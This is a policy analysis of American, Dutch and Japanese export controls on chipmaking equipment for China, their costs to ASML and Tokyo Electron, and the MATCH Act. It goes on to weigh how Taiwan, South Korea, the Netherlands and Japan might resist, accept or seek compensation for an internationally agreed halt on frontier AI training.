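On 7 October 2022 the United States barred American companies from exporting to China very advanced chips and the technology for making them, and barred American citizens and residents from helping to make advanced chips there. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, called the rules unilateral in a letter to parliament, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022). The rules affected Dutch companies only indirectly, through American subsidiaries and staff. According to the letter, the Dutch government was trying to clear up uncertainty for its companies and was discussing with Washington how the rules might unintentionally distort competition between suppliers.

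The United States needed the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan because their companies could have taken over the sales that American companies had to give up. JD Supra suggests that the American rules might have held China back for a decade, but with Dutch and Japanese help China could have recovered within a couple of years.

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an agreement in January 2023 but published no text. Dutch members of parliament had already asked what the Netherlands would get in return for limiting exports, and whether the limits were proportionate. The answers referred them to Schreinemacher's letter and a confidential briefing (Tweede Kamer, 2022). The Dutch and Japanese governments did not reveal their plans until March (TechHQ, *Chip war*).

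On 8 March Schreinemacher announced that exporters would need a licence for the most advanced deposition machines and immersion DUV machines. DUV (deep ultraviolet) lithography is the generation before EUV, and immersion machines print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Her letter, in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), gave national and international security as the reason. The Netherlands would have preferred a joint decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates such controls, but Russia is a member and could have blocked it. The rule took effect on 1 September. It does not mention China, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) describes it as "country-neutral".

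Japan announced controls on 23 types of equipment on 31 March and put them into force on 23 July. They covered machines for cleaning, deposition, etching, lithography and testing, among others. The industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the aim was to prevent military use of Japanese technology and denied that the controls targeted any one country. But exporters could use a simpler procedure for 42 friendly countries and regions, while every sale to China needed its own licence.

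The Dutch and Japanese controls were narrower than the American ones. Neither government stopped its citizens from working for Chinese chipmakers, and both let their companies keep servicing machines in Chinese factories, even models they could no longer sell there. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this servicing a major gap, because the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to do the same. Schreinemacher said the Dutch government had chosen its targets "surgically" to avoid unnecessary disruption. According to parliamentary answers in the Tweede Kamer (2023), it also wanted to spare trade in mainstream technology.

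Japan and the Netherlands were also slow to impose controls. The Japanese rule came nine months after the American one, and the Dutch rule almost eleven months after it. ASML could then ship some of the newly restricted machines under Dutch licences until the end of 2023.

### Later tightening

In October 2023 the United States claimed control over exports of two older models of ASML's immersion machines if they contained any American parts and were going to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own export licences for the same models, which moved the decision on each sale from Washington to The Hague. The Dutch government added some measuring and inspection machines to its controls in April 2025. Japan also extended its control list, for example to electron microscopes for examining chips.

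The United States rewarded this cooperation in December 2024. It extended its rules to many more foreign-made machines but exempted those from Japan and the Netherlands because both countries had their own controls.

A bill now before Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would make that exemption much harder to keep. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the administration would have 60 days to list the equipment and factories concerned. The Commerce Department would then have 150 days to negotiate matching controls with the allies, mainly the Netherlands and Japan. If the talks failed, the department would apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. A summary from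 the bill's Senate sponsor lists five Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, that would lose all foreign machines, servicing and technical support (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the current Dutch trade minister, objects mainly to American law governing Dutch exports. Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, told parliament that the bill starts from the presumption that governments will refuse every licence for China, while the Netherlands judges each application separately. He also warned that such broad measures could hurt chip companies' revenue and market position. He nevertheless shares the allies' general concern about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology.

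The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill. The Standard's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* reports that Sjoerdsma met the American commerce secretary and members of Congress in Washington. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). But the Netherlands still works with Washington on chips, and in July it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI and chip supply chains.

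The MATCH Act's prospects have improved since the summer. Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported in July that senators planned to put it into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Lawmakers of both parties then called for tougher controls, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) quotes Sjoerdsma as saying that the main Dutch priority was to get the act out of the defence bill. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that on 5 December Congress was still aiming for a final vote before its holiday break.

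Industry lobbying has narrowed the bill, according to *S.4281 · H.R.8170 · 119th Congress*, an unsigned online guide. Within two weeks of introducing it, the sponsors dropped a ban on selling cryogenic etching machines anywhere in China and softened the clause on servicing, but kept the restrictions on immersion lithography. America's Lam Research and Japan's Tokyo Electron both sell cryogenic etching machines, while only ASML and Japan's Nikon make immersion lithography machines. If the guide is right, the change protected Lam and Tokyo Electron but left ASML exposed. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes that the bill is partly meant to end the disadvantage American machine makers face in China.

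### What the controls cost

ASML said on the day of the Dutch announcement that it expected no material effect on its finances (*Statement regarding additional export controls*, 2023). That forecast proved too cautious. The table shows sales to China around the time the rules took effect. Tokyo Electron's figures are approximate and cover the twelve months from April of each year.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
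|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, sales to China | €2.9 billion | €7.3 billion | €10.2 billion |
| Share of ASML's sales | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| Tokyo Electron, sales to China | ¥530 billion | ¥810 billion | ¥1,000 billion |
| Share of Tokyo Electron's sales | 24% | 44% | 41% |

Part of the increase was a rush to buy before the rules took effect. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, when the Dutch rule came into force. ASML was also filling old orders. It said it had met less than half of Chinese customers' demand in the previous two years, and when other chipmakers postponed deliveries in 2023, it sent the machines to China. China's share was still 49 per cent in the first half of 2024, after the Dutch rule had taken full effect, probably in part because customers feared further controls.

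Sales of older machines to China made up for sales of the ones it could no longer buy. Chinese factories were expanding production of ordinary chips for cars, appliances and industry, and these chips can be made without the newest equipment. ASML estimated in early 2024 that the latest Dutch and American restrictions would affect 10 to 15 per cent of its machine sales to China. At 2023 levels that was €0.6 billion to €1 billion, or 2 to 3.5 per cent of the company's total sales.

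Demand outside China did not fill the gap at first. ASML's sales to the rest of the world were about €18 billion in both 2022 and 2024, so China provided all of its growth over those two years. Tokyo Electron's sales outside China fell by almost two-fifths in the year from April 2023, during the memory slump. The controls did little harm partly because China was, for a while, the best customer for everything they didn't cover. By 2024 China was spending $38 billion a year on imported chipmaking equipment, or 39 per cent of the main suppliers' revenue, according to a House committee report cited in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*.

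Later, with the AI boom, demand from outside China replaced Chinese demand as the source of ASML's growth. China accounted for 33 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to the question that Sjoerdsma answered in May, and ASML expects about 20 per cent in 2026. With total sales rising from €32.7 billion to about €44.5 billion, those shares imply that sales to China would fall from almost €11 billion to about €9 billion, while sales to everyone else would rise by nearly €14 billion. ASML would still sell about three times as much to China as in 2022.

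These figures exclude the sales that ASML was never able to make. Chinese chipmakers would surely have bought EUV machines if they could, perhaps in large numbers. However, for much of this period ASML struggled to make enough EUV machines for its other customers, so the ban mostly changed who received them. The ban would have cost ASML more in years when it had spare capacity.

The MATCH Act would cost much more than the existing rules. 葉 reports an estimate by the bank JPMorgan that it would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a figure of up to $9 billion for the sales at risk, which is most of the company's business in China. The JPMorgan estimate is probably the better guide to the actual loss, because ASML could still sell some machines to Chinese factories that the bill does not single out, and it has other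 customers waiting. At ASML's 2026 sales, 10 per cent would be about €4.5 billion a year. If three-fifths of that would otherwise have stayed in the Netherlands, the country would lose just over 0.2 per cent of its GDP.

### China's countermeasures

China has threatened both countries but has been careful not to lose access to their chipmaking machines. A Dutch newspaper reported in March 2023 that China had warned the cabinet about the restrictions on ASML, and the minister had to respond to this in parliament (Tweede Kamer's *China* (2023)). In August 2023 China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some specialised chips and optical equipment. China produces nearly all of the world's gallium. In 2024 Chinese officials reportedly also warned Japan that China would retaliate economically against tighter controls, and Toyota worried about its mineral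 supply.

In 2025, a dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars, gave the Netherlands a better idea of the harm Chinese retaliation could do. After the Dutch government took control of the company, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries began to run short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order within about seven weeks. The dispute showed that China could do more harm by withholding cheap parts than by refusing to buy expensive chipmaking machines, which were not part of the dispute.

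China has since prepared for American laws like the MATCH Act. Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in June that a Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside their own country, and that China plans a list of foreign organisations and people that help carry out such laws. ASML could end up on that list if it obeyed the American law, or lose access to American parts if it did not.

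### Why the two governments accepted

American pressure best explains the timing. Before the licence lapsed, the United States asked the Netherlands to block EUV sales, and the Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 came less than a year after the American ones. In 2024 the Netherlands took over a control that the United States had already imposed. The pressure works because Dutch and Japanese machines contain American technology. ASML's light sources, for example, come from a subsidiary in San Diego. If the United States was going to restrict the machines anyway, a national rule at least let the Dutch government decide on the licences.

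Their alliances with the United States made it hard for the Netherlands and Japan to refuse its request for export controls. The Netherlands relies on NATO, and Japan hosts about 50,000 American troops. But the Dutch government has still fought the MATCH Act, so an ally can evidently refuse US demands on chips, at least when it considers them unreasonable.

Both governments also seem to have believed the security argument. The Dutch framework was almost two years old when the United States issued its 2022 rules, although it came after the first American requests. Japan had its own reasons to worry about Chinese military power, since it has a territorial dispute with China and would be close to any war over Taiwan. But security alone does not explain why both countries left servicing and older machines unrestricted, because a government concerned only with China's military would have restricted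 those too.

The low cost of the controls helps explain why both governments accepted them. Each chose rules that its companies could tolerate, and loopholes kept the cost low. The change in the Dutch position between 2023 and 2026 fits this explanation. The alliance, the security concern and the American technology in the machines remained, but the cost had risen from around 3 per cent of ASML's sales to about 10 per cent.

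The MATCH Act differs from the 2023 rules in more than cost, so comparing them does not cleanly isolate the effect of cost. In 2023 the Dutch government negotiated the terms and wrote the rule itself, whereas under the MATCH Act Congress would set a deadline and a penalty. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Relations between Europe and the Trump administration are also worse. Cost and control probably both matter, and it is hard to say which matters more. The safest reading is that the two countries accepted controls because they could shape them and expected them to cost little, after American pressure had made doing nothing unattractive.

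### Which reasons would apply to a halt

The United States would have even more power over the exporters in a halt. In 2023 it needed Dutch and Japanese help because their companies could otherwise sell to China, but it could reduce chip orders without that help because American companies place most of them. If Washington ordered American developers to stop training, ASML's customers would scale back their plans whether or not the Dutch government agreed.

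The exporters' consent would matter for enforcing a halt, because Scher and colleagues' draft relies on inspectors in chip factories and a ban on most sales to non-members, and a supplier country could obstruct both. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This concentration makes a halt easier to enforce if the few supplier countries cooperate, but it also gives each of them more bargaining power.

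Belfield proposes rewarding countries that accept international rules on AI with access to advanced chips. That would be a good incentive for a country that imports chips, but it offers much less to the Netherlands or Japan, whose companies need customers who are free to buy.

A halt would need a different security argument from the one behind the existing controls. Those controls keep a technology from a particular rival, though Dutch law avoids saying so, and friendly countries can still buy it. A halt would restrict friendly countries too, so the exporting governments would have to believe that more capable AI was dangerous whoever had it. The third aim of the Dutch framework, to preserve technological leadership, could also conflict with limits on chip research like those in Scher and colleagues' draft. A worldwide halt would, however, actually be country-neutral, as the Dutch government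 says its controls should be.

In the current disputes, the exporters risk Chinese retaliation when they comply with US demands. If China led a halt together with the United States, it would have no reason to punish countries for complying and might instead punish them for refusing. The Netherlands and Japan would then face pressure from both countries to comply, with no other large market to turn to.

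A partnership with China might restore some of ASML's sales. China could ask for access to EUV machines as a condition of joining, and Chinese chipmakers would be eager to buy them. But the United States would have to agree, and it would be odd for governments that wanted to limit AI to equip a new group of AI chip factories, so ASML could not count on these sales.

The low cost of the controls is the explanation least likely to apply to a halt. When the controls stopped one kind of sale, Chinese buyers bought older machines instead, and the AI boom later brought more orders from elsewhere. A halt would reduce AI orders everywhere at once, and chipmakers with spare capacity would not want older machines either. If AI use only doubled in the first year of a broad halt, ASML could eventually lose 30 to 43 per cent of its revenue. That is three to four times the loss that JPMorgan expects from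 the MATCH Act, which the Dutch government is already fighting.

The cost might still look low at first, because ASML would be delivering machines from its backlog. A government could agree to a halt in its first months and turn against it a year or two later, when the backlog ran out. Stockpiling before the halt could also hide the loss, as it did in 2023.

A narrow halt that left inference growing as planned would be the closest match to the 2023 rules. Chip purchases in the first year would fall only 4.5 per cent short of plan, and machine makers could keep servicing everything they had sold without creating a loophole, as servicing did under the controls on China. But those controls expanded from EUV to newer immersion machines, then to older ones and inspection tools, and Congress now wants to add servicing. Governments would have a similar reason to widen a narrow halt if developers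 kept improving their models under the limit, and each expansion would increase the exporters' losses.

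## Whether the four governments would resist, accept or ask for compensation

If the United States and China agreed on a halt, the four exporters would most likely eventually accept it and bargain over the terms. Refusing would not bring back orders from American companies that could no longer train models. But inspectors would need the exporters' help to track new chips and restrict chipmaking machines, so each government could ask for something in return. South Korea would probably resist longest, because it has the most to lose and wants to develop leading AI models itself.

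### What chip companies have obtained at home

In early 2024 ASML was considering other countries for its expansion. It complained about a stricter Dutch migration policy and too little spending on infrastructure, according to Bocconi University's *Project Beethoven*. That March the Dutch government responded with a €2.51 billion package for the Eindhoven region. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands to invest €2.5 billion to strengthen business climate* (2024) lists about €1.06 billion for public transport and roads, €425 million towards nearly 20,000 extra homes, and €450 million by 2030 to train workers.

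The package did not loosen migration policy. It offered only a study of the overloaded power grid, and new tax incentives still needed parliament's approval. Reuters' *Dutch will spend $2.7 billion on improving infrastructure to keep ASML* (2024) reported that ASML welcomed the plan but was still deciding where to grow. The company has since put its own money into the region, including €93 million for transport, according to ASML's *Improved accessibility and future-proof mobility for MRE* (2025). The government also said it would adjust its spending if the industry's investment plans changed, so a halt could reduce public money for Eindhoven just as the region was losing work.

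In February 2025 South Korea's chip industry association asked for infrastructure, research support and an exemption from the 52-hour limit on the working week (The Asia Business Daily's *The Semiconductor Act Exempting the 52-Hour Workweek Must Be Promptly Passed*). Parliament passed a chip support law in January 2026 by 199 votes to 0, but the ruling party kept the working-hours exemption out. The law provides for power, water and roads, faster permits and exemptions from feasibility studies (The Asia Business Daily's *"Semiconductor Special Act" Passes National Assembly Plenary Session*). A special state account will fund the support until 2036 (The Asia Business Daily's *Jinwook Jung's "Special Act on Strengthening and Supporting the Semiconductor Industry"*).

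South Korea's industry minister revived the working-hours exemption in August 2026 as part of a plan for new industrial zones, including an 800 trillion won ($594 billion) chip cluster in the southwest. A bill introduced in October would let research staff with incomes in the top 3 per cent agree longer hours with their employers. Jung (2026) reported in *Ruling party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions* that a union confederation with more than a million members condemned the plan, and that the ruling party promised a second version without the exemption. Lim (2026) reported in *Why labor disputes are stalling Korea's regional industrial ambitions* that four competing bills had stalled in parliament by late November.

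The exemption may not matter much to the companies. The Asia Business Daily's *Calls for Semiconductor Rule Relaxation, but Only 4 Applications Filed* (2026) reports that SK Hynix applied for extra research hours only five times between March 2025 and June 2026. The company's researchers who had permission to work longer averaged 46.3 hours a week, well below the ordinary limit.

TSMC is so large that Taiwan's government has to plan around it. The company uses close to a tenth of the island's electricity. It has got the power it needs, but its finance chief said in October 2024 that the price it paid for electricity in Taiwan had roughly doubled in a few years. TSMC has also been free to build abroad, within limits. When it pledged a further $100 billion for the United States in July 2026, the government said it would work to keep the most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's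 *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

Japan has concentrated its support on factories. TSMC wanted help paying for its Kumamoto plants, and the government covered almost 40 per cent of the cost. Rapidus asked for capital and help with borrowing and is getting both, but the government cannot give it customers. Machine makers such as Tokyo Electron, which would lose export orders in a halt, have probably received much less public money.

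Chip companies get money and infrastructure fairly easily, but they often fail to get measures that many voters oppose, such as longer working hours or more immigration. Supporters of an AI halt have no organisation in these countries comparable to South Korea's unions, so companies could lobby against a halt with less opposition than they face on those issues. However, the Dutch government restricted ASML's exports in 2023 despite the company's importance.

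### What a halt would need from the exporters

Inspectors could not easily track new AI chips without Taiwan's cooperation, because TSMC makes most of the chips and its records would show who had received them. Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, thinks the United States is unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). If he is right, inspectors would still need Taiwan's cooperation despite TSMC's plants in Arizona.

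South Korea could help check TSMC's figures. Each of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs carries eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If memory makers had sold 10 million stacks for these GPUs and TSMC reported only 1 million finished GPUs, 2 million stacks would be unaccounted for, enough for 250,000 undeclared GPUs. The check would not catch chips that don't use high-bandwidth memory, like Nvidia's Groq 3.

The Netherlands controls the supply of new EUV machines, but a factory that already has them can keep making chips. Japanese machine makers have American competitors for several kinds of equipment, but Japan could disrupt production faster by withholding materials, because factories use up light-sensitive films every day. In 2019 Japan tightened export controls on these films and two other materials needed by South Korean chipmakers, who then had to search urgently for other suppliers.

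South Korea also matters as a possible AI developer. Scher and colleagues warn that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country could catch up, probably within a couple of years. South Korea wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers and makes its own memory chips. The United States and China would therefore need South Korea to stop training large models as well as open its factories.

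The exporters' bargaining power would be greatest before tracking began. The world's stock of AI computing has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, or 8 per cent a month. If one government delayed inspections for three months, the stock could grow by 27 per cent before inspectors had a reliable count of new chips. Most of the new chips would still go to known data centres, but if even a small share went missing, it could be enough to train a banned model.

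A government could use this power to ask for a say in the rules. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council can add states with "specific leverage over AI development", a description that could fit all four exporters. But the draft favours a small council that can act quickly, so the founders might not want to admit them all.

### Why refusing would be difficult

A supplier that refused to join a halt would have few customers outside it, because the agreement would include both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to attract reluctant states, and propose economic sanctions if these incentives fail.

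South Korea has recently given way to American economic pressure. President Trump threatened to raise tariffs on South Korean goods from 15 to 25 per cent unless parliament approved a trade agreement. In March 2026 parliament voted 226 to 8 for a law committing the country to invest $350 billion in American industries, according to JURIST's *South Korea commits $350 billion to US strategic industries* (2026). The United States also keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea, so a long dispute could put the country's security at risk as well as its trade.

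The United States can also apply pressure by restricting access to its AI models. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reports that it imposed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. Ha Jung-woo, vice chairman of South Korea's presidential AI council, warned that such controls could return at any time and called for the country to keep building its own AI. Dependence on American models could lead South Korea to accept a halt under American pressure, or to resist one so that it can keep training its own models.

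For now, American pressure works against a halt. Trump said in September that he would not allow the "destruction" of the AI industry and announced a government "AI Force", according to Japan Today's *Trump says he will not tolerate attempts to slow AI growth*. An ally that wanted to stay on good terms with Washington would have no reason to propose a halt, but would have a strong reason to support one if US policy changed.

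Taiwan has the most valuable factories but the weakest diplomatic position. It is not a member of the United Nations, and China opposes its joining most treaties. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, Taiwan could accept the rules, but it could hardly win a seat on a council that China helped to lead. It would have to rely on the United States to represent its interests while the United States was also making concessions to China.

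Among the other three governments, the Netherlands would start from a different position than Japan and South Korea. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign first and then press other states to join. As a NATO member, the Netherlands could help write such an agreement, while Japan and South Korea might have to respond to a finished text.

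### What the governments have said about slowing AI

South Korea rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. Deputy prime minister Bae Kyung-hoon wrote on 16 September that the country could not risk slowing down. He argued that slowing down is a completely different matter for a country that is ahead than for one still catching up (안, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"*). He wanted safety measures to speed up along with AI. Ha made a similar argument at a seminar on the slowdown debate on 1 October, acknowledging that the risks had grown but calling safe frontier AI essential to South Korea's ambitions (박, 2026, *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”*).

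Bae's argument is stronger against a slowdown that applies to South Korea alone than against a worldwide halt. If American and Chinese developers stopped too, South Korea's gap with them would stop widening. But South Korea could not close it either, because the draft caps training below the size of many models the leaders already have.

Taiwan's government was more cautious but no more enthusiastic. On 17 September a cabinet spokesperson said AI was still an important global trend and the government would keep promoting it (謝, *AI「降速」聲浪！*, 2026). Officials also pointed to strong customer demand and to a basic law on AI that took effect in January, and said they would respond as the industry and international politics changed. In October President Lai Ching-te predicted that the world would rely increasingly on Taiwan's chips as demand for AI grew (Focus Taiwan, *AI demand highlights Taiwan's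 semiconductor capabilities*, 2026).

Japan's government worries more about falling behind in AI than about going too fast. In June its digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, warned that the country could become an "AI colony" (Stanciuc, *Japan risks becoming an ‘AI colony’, its digital minister warns*, 2026). By late November a government council was discussing how to remove rules that hinder the use of AI (News On Japan, *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*). Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for international cooperation on AI at a French-hosted meeting that month (*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, 2026), but this could mean shared safety tests as easily as limits on training.

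European law is the clearest guide to the Dutch position. The EU's AI Act, which applies in the Netherlands, places extra safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP but does not ban such training. That threshold is ten times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft.

These statements show that none of the four governments is likely to propose a halt. They are weaker evidence of how the governments would respond to an agreement between the United States and China. South Korea and Taiwan's cabinet were responding to a voluntary plan that Washington opposed, and the other statements were not responses to any proposal for a slowdown.

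### The arguments for each response

A government has good political reasons to resist. A halt would cost a few companies, their workers and their regions a great deal, while the whole world would share the benefit of a lower risk from AI. SK Hynix's employees, whose bonuses depend on profits, would notice the loss immediately, but voters might never know whether the halt had prevented a disaster.

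Resistance would work best before the United States decided whether to ban training. An exporter could lobby Washington, dispute the evidence of danger or argue for a narrow halt. After a ban, it could obstruct inspections, but TSMC and SK Hynix would still lose the orders. Governments that understood this would probably stop opposing a halt and try to prevent limits on inference or chip production instead.

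The four governments would have more reason to accept a halt if AI use kept growing. If it grew as planned, even a broad halt would cost Taiwan just under 3 per cent of its GDP, and South Korea would avoid most of its possible loss. Accepting would protect the exporters' remaining business and their alliances with the United States.

The shared risk from advanced AI could outweigh even the larger losses. Suppose a halt costs South Korea 14 per cent of its GDP for three years, or 42 per cent of one year's GDP. If the government values each of the next 30 years of national income equally, the halt is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing all that income by at least 1.4 percentage points. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from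 advanced AI. A halt that removed a seventh of a 10 per cent risk would meet that threshold.

This calculation depends on the government believing the warnings and on its cooperation making a difference. A small country can usually leave others to prevent a global danger, but an exporter that makes most of the world's AI processors or memory cannot assume that a halt would succeed without it.

The same facts support a request for payment. The exporters would suffer unusually large losses from a policy that benefited everyone and required their help. Lithuania offers a precedent. It agreed to close its Ignalina nuclear power plant in order to join the European Union, and the EU has paid well over €1 billion towards the cost.

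South Korea's claim for compensation would be the largest but also the hardest to defend. Most of its loss would come from lower memory prices, which would benefit buyers everywhere. Its chip exports would still be well above their 2025 level, and foreign taxpayers would be reluctant to compensate it for the end of an extraordinary boom.

### What compensation could cost

In a broad halt where AI use only doubled in the first year, Taiwan could lose about $60 billion to $70 billion of national income a year. South Korea could lose $200 billion to $300 billion, the Netherlands roughly $9 billion to $13 billion, and Japan up to $14 billion. The total is about $280 billion to $400 billion, around three-quarters of it in South Korea. The next table compares some possible payments with these losses.

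| Form of help | Example | Yearly cost | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase guarantee | Buy half of the AI chips that TSMC fails to sell | $20 billion | About a quarter of Taiwan's loss, if a fifth of the money pays for foreign inputs |
| Price support | Make up half of a 40% fall in the price of Korean memory | $100 billion | A third to a half of South Korea's loss |
| Cheap loans | Lend suppliers €5 billion at 3 points below the market rate | €150 million | Little lost income, but fewer bankruptcies |
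| Tariff relief | Cut American tariffs by 10 points on $100 billion of Korean goods | $10 billion | 3–5% of South Korea's loss |
| Security commitment | An American promise to help defend Taiwan | No fixed cost, but a risk of war | None of the lost income |

Purchase guarantees would complicate a halt, because inspectors would have to track chips that would not otherwise have been sold. Governments could avoid wasting some of these chips by using them for safety research. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University, argued in September that a slowdown could raise demand for Korean memory, because safety research needs a lot of computing. A colleague, Lee Seong-yeop, thought weaker competition might reduce demand instead (안, 최 and 서, 2026, *美서 불붙인 'AI 감속론'*).

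Lee is more likely to be right about a broad halt. Suppose the world has 100 AI chips and had planned to buy 200 more over the next year, but its other AI use only doubles. If governments also pay for safety research that starts with 5 chips and doubles, purchases rise from 62 chips to 72, and the shortfall from the plan is 64 per cent instead of 69. The ten extra chips are 5 per cent of planned purchases, or about $50 billion at the current spending of nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres.

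Loans cost the lender the least if borrowers repay them. TSMC and SK Hynix have little need for loans, but smaller suppliers that had built factories for orders that never came could benefit from them. A €5 billion loan programme would be twice the size of the Dutch package for Eindhoven but would cost much less if the suppliers survived and repaid it.

Tariff relief would be politically easier than a direct payment, because the American government would not have to pay cash to a foreign industry. Washington could also let South Korea postpone its $350 billion of investments. Spread evenly over ten years, they would cost $35 billion a year. A delay would help South Korea keep foreign currency at home, but the country would lose any returns on the postponed investments.

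A promise of defence could be worth more to Taiwan than money. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has had no treaty obligation to defend it since 1980. China would almost certainly reject a formal promise in an agreement that it led. Taiwan might instead obtain continued arms sales, and perhaps American or international inspectors rather than Chinese ones in its chip factories.

Full compensation is unlikely because American and Chinese taxpayers would probably not agree to pay hundreds of billions of dollars a year to profitable foreign industries. A realistic settlement would include loans for weak suppliers, some trade concessions, and influence over how the halt worked.

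### How the four responses would differ

The table covers a scenario in which the United States and China lead a broad halt and AI use doubles in the first year. It measures Taiwan's loss against planned growth and South Korea's against its present income.

| | Taiwan | South Korea | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible loss (share of GDP) | 6–7% | 9–14% | 0.7–1% | Up to 0.3% |
| Source of bargaining power | Most advanced AI processors | Most high-bandwidth memory; its own AI models | All EUV machines | Light-sensitive films; several kinds of machine |
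| Main weakness | Needs American protection; cannot join most treaties | Exposed to American tariffs; needs American protection | American parts in ASML's machines | Needs American protection; has American competitors |
| Official line on AI | Keep promoting it and adapt to events | No slowdown, but faster safety work | EU safety duties for the largest models | Promote AI and cooperate internationally |
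| Likely response | Accept under American pressure | Resist, then bargain | Accept if it can shape the rules | Accept |
| Likely request | Security and acceptable inspectors | Trade relief and access to foreign models | A say over machine exports | Access to foreign models |

Japan would probably be the most willing of the four to accept a halt, because the loss would be small compared with its economy and its alliance with the United States is important to it. Its main objection would be that a halt could leave it dependent on American and Chinese models for many years. Guaranteed access to existing models would partly address that objection and cost little.

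The Netherlands could also afford the loss, but it would object to an Executive Council veto over ASML's sales, just as it objects to the MATCH Act. A seat on the council, or a promise to approve sales to inspected factories, might matter more to the Dutch than a subsidy.

Taiwan has much more to lose, but it is the least able to risk a dispute with the United States. It would probably accept American inspectors and try to exclude Chinese ones. If the United States would not agree to that, Taiwan might resist even a halt that cost it little money, because Chinese inspectors could learn how its most valuable factories worked.

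Unlike the others, South Korea wants to compete in AI development as well as sell the hardware. Trade relief would cover only a small part of its losses, and money would not compensate for giving up its own frontier models. Its government would probably oppose a halt until Washington threatened tariffs or sanctions, then ask for guaranteed access to American models and permission to keep improving its memory chips. South Korea could accept a narrow halt more easily if AI use kept growing, but it would still have to keep its own models below the training limit.
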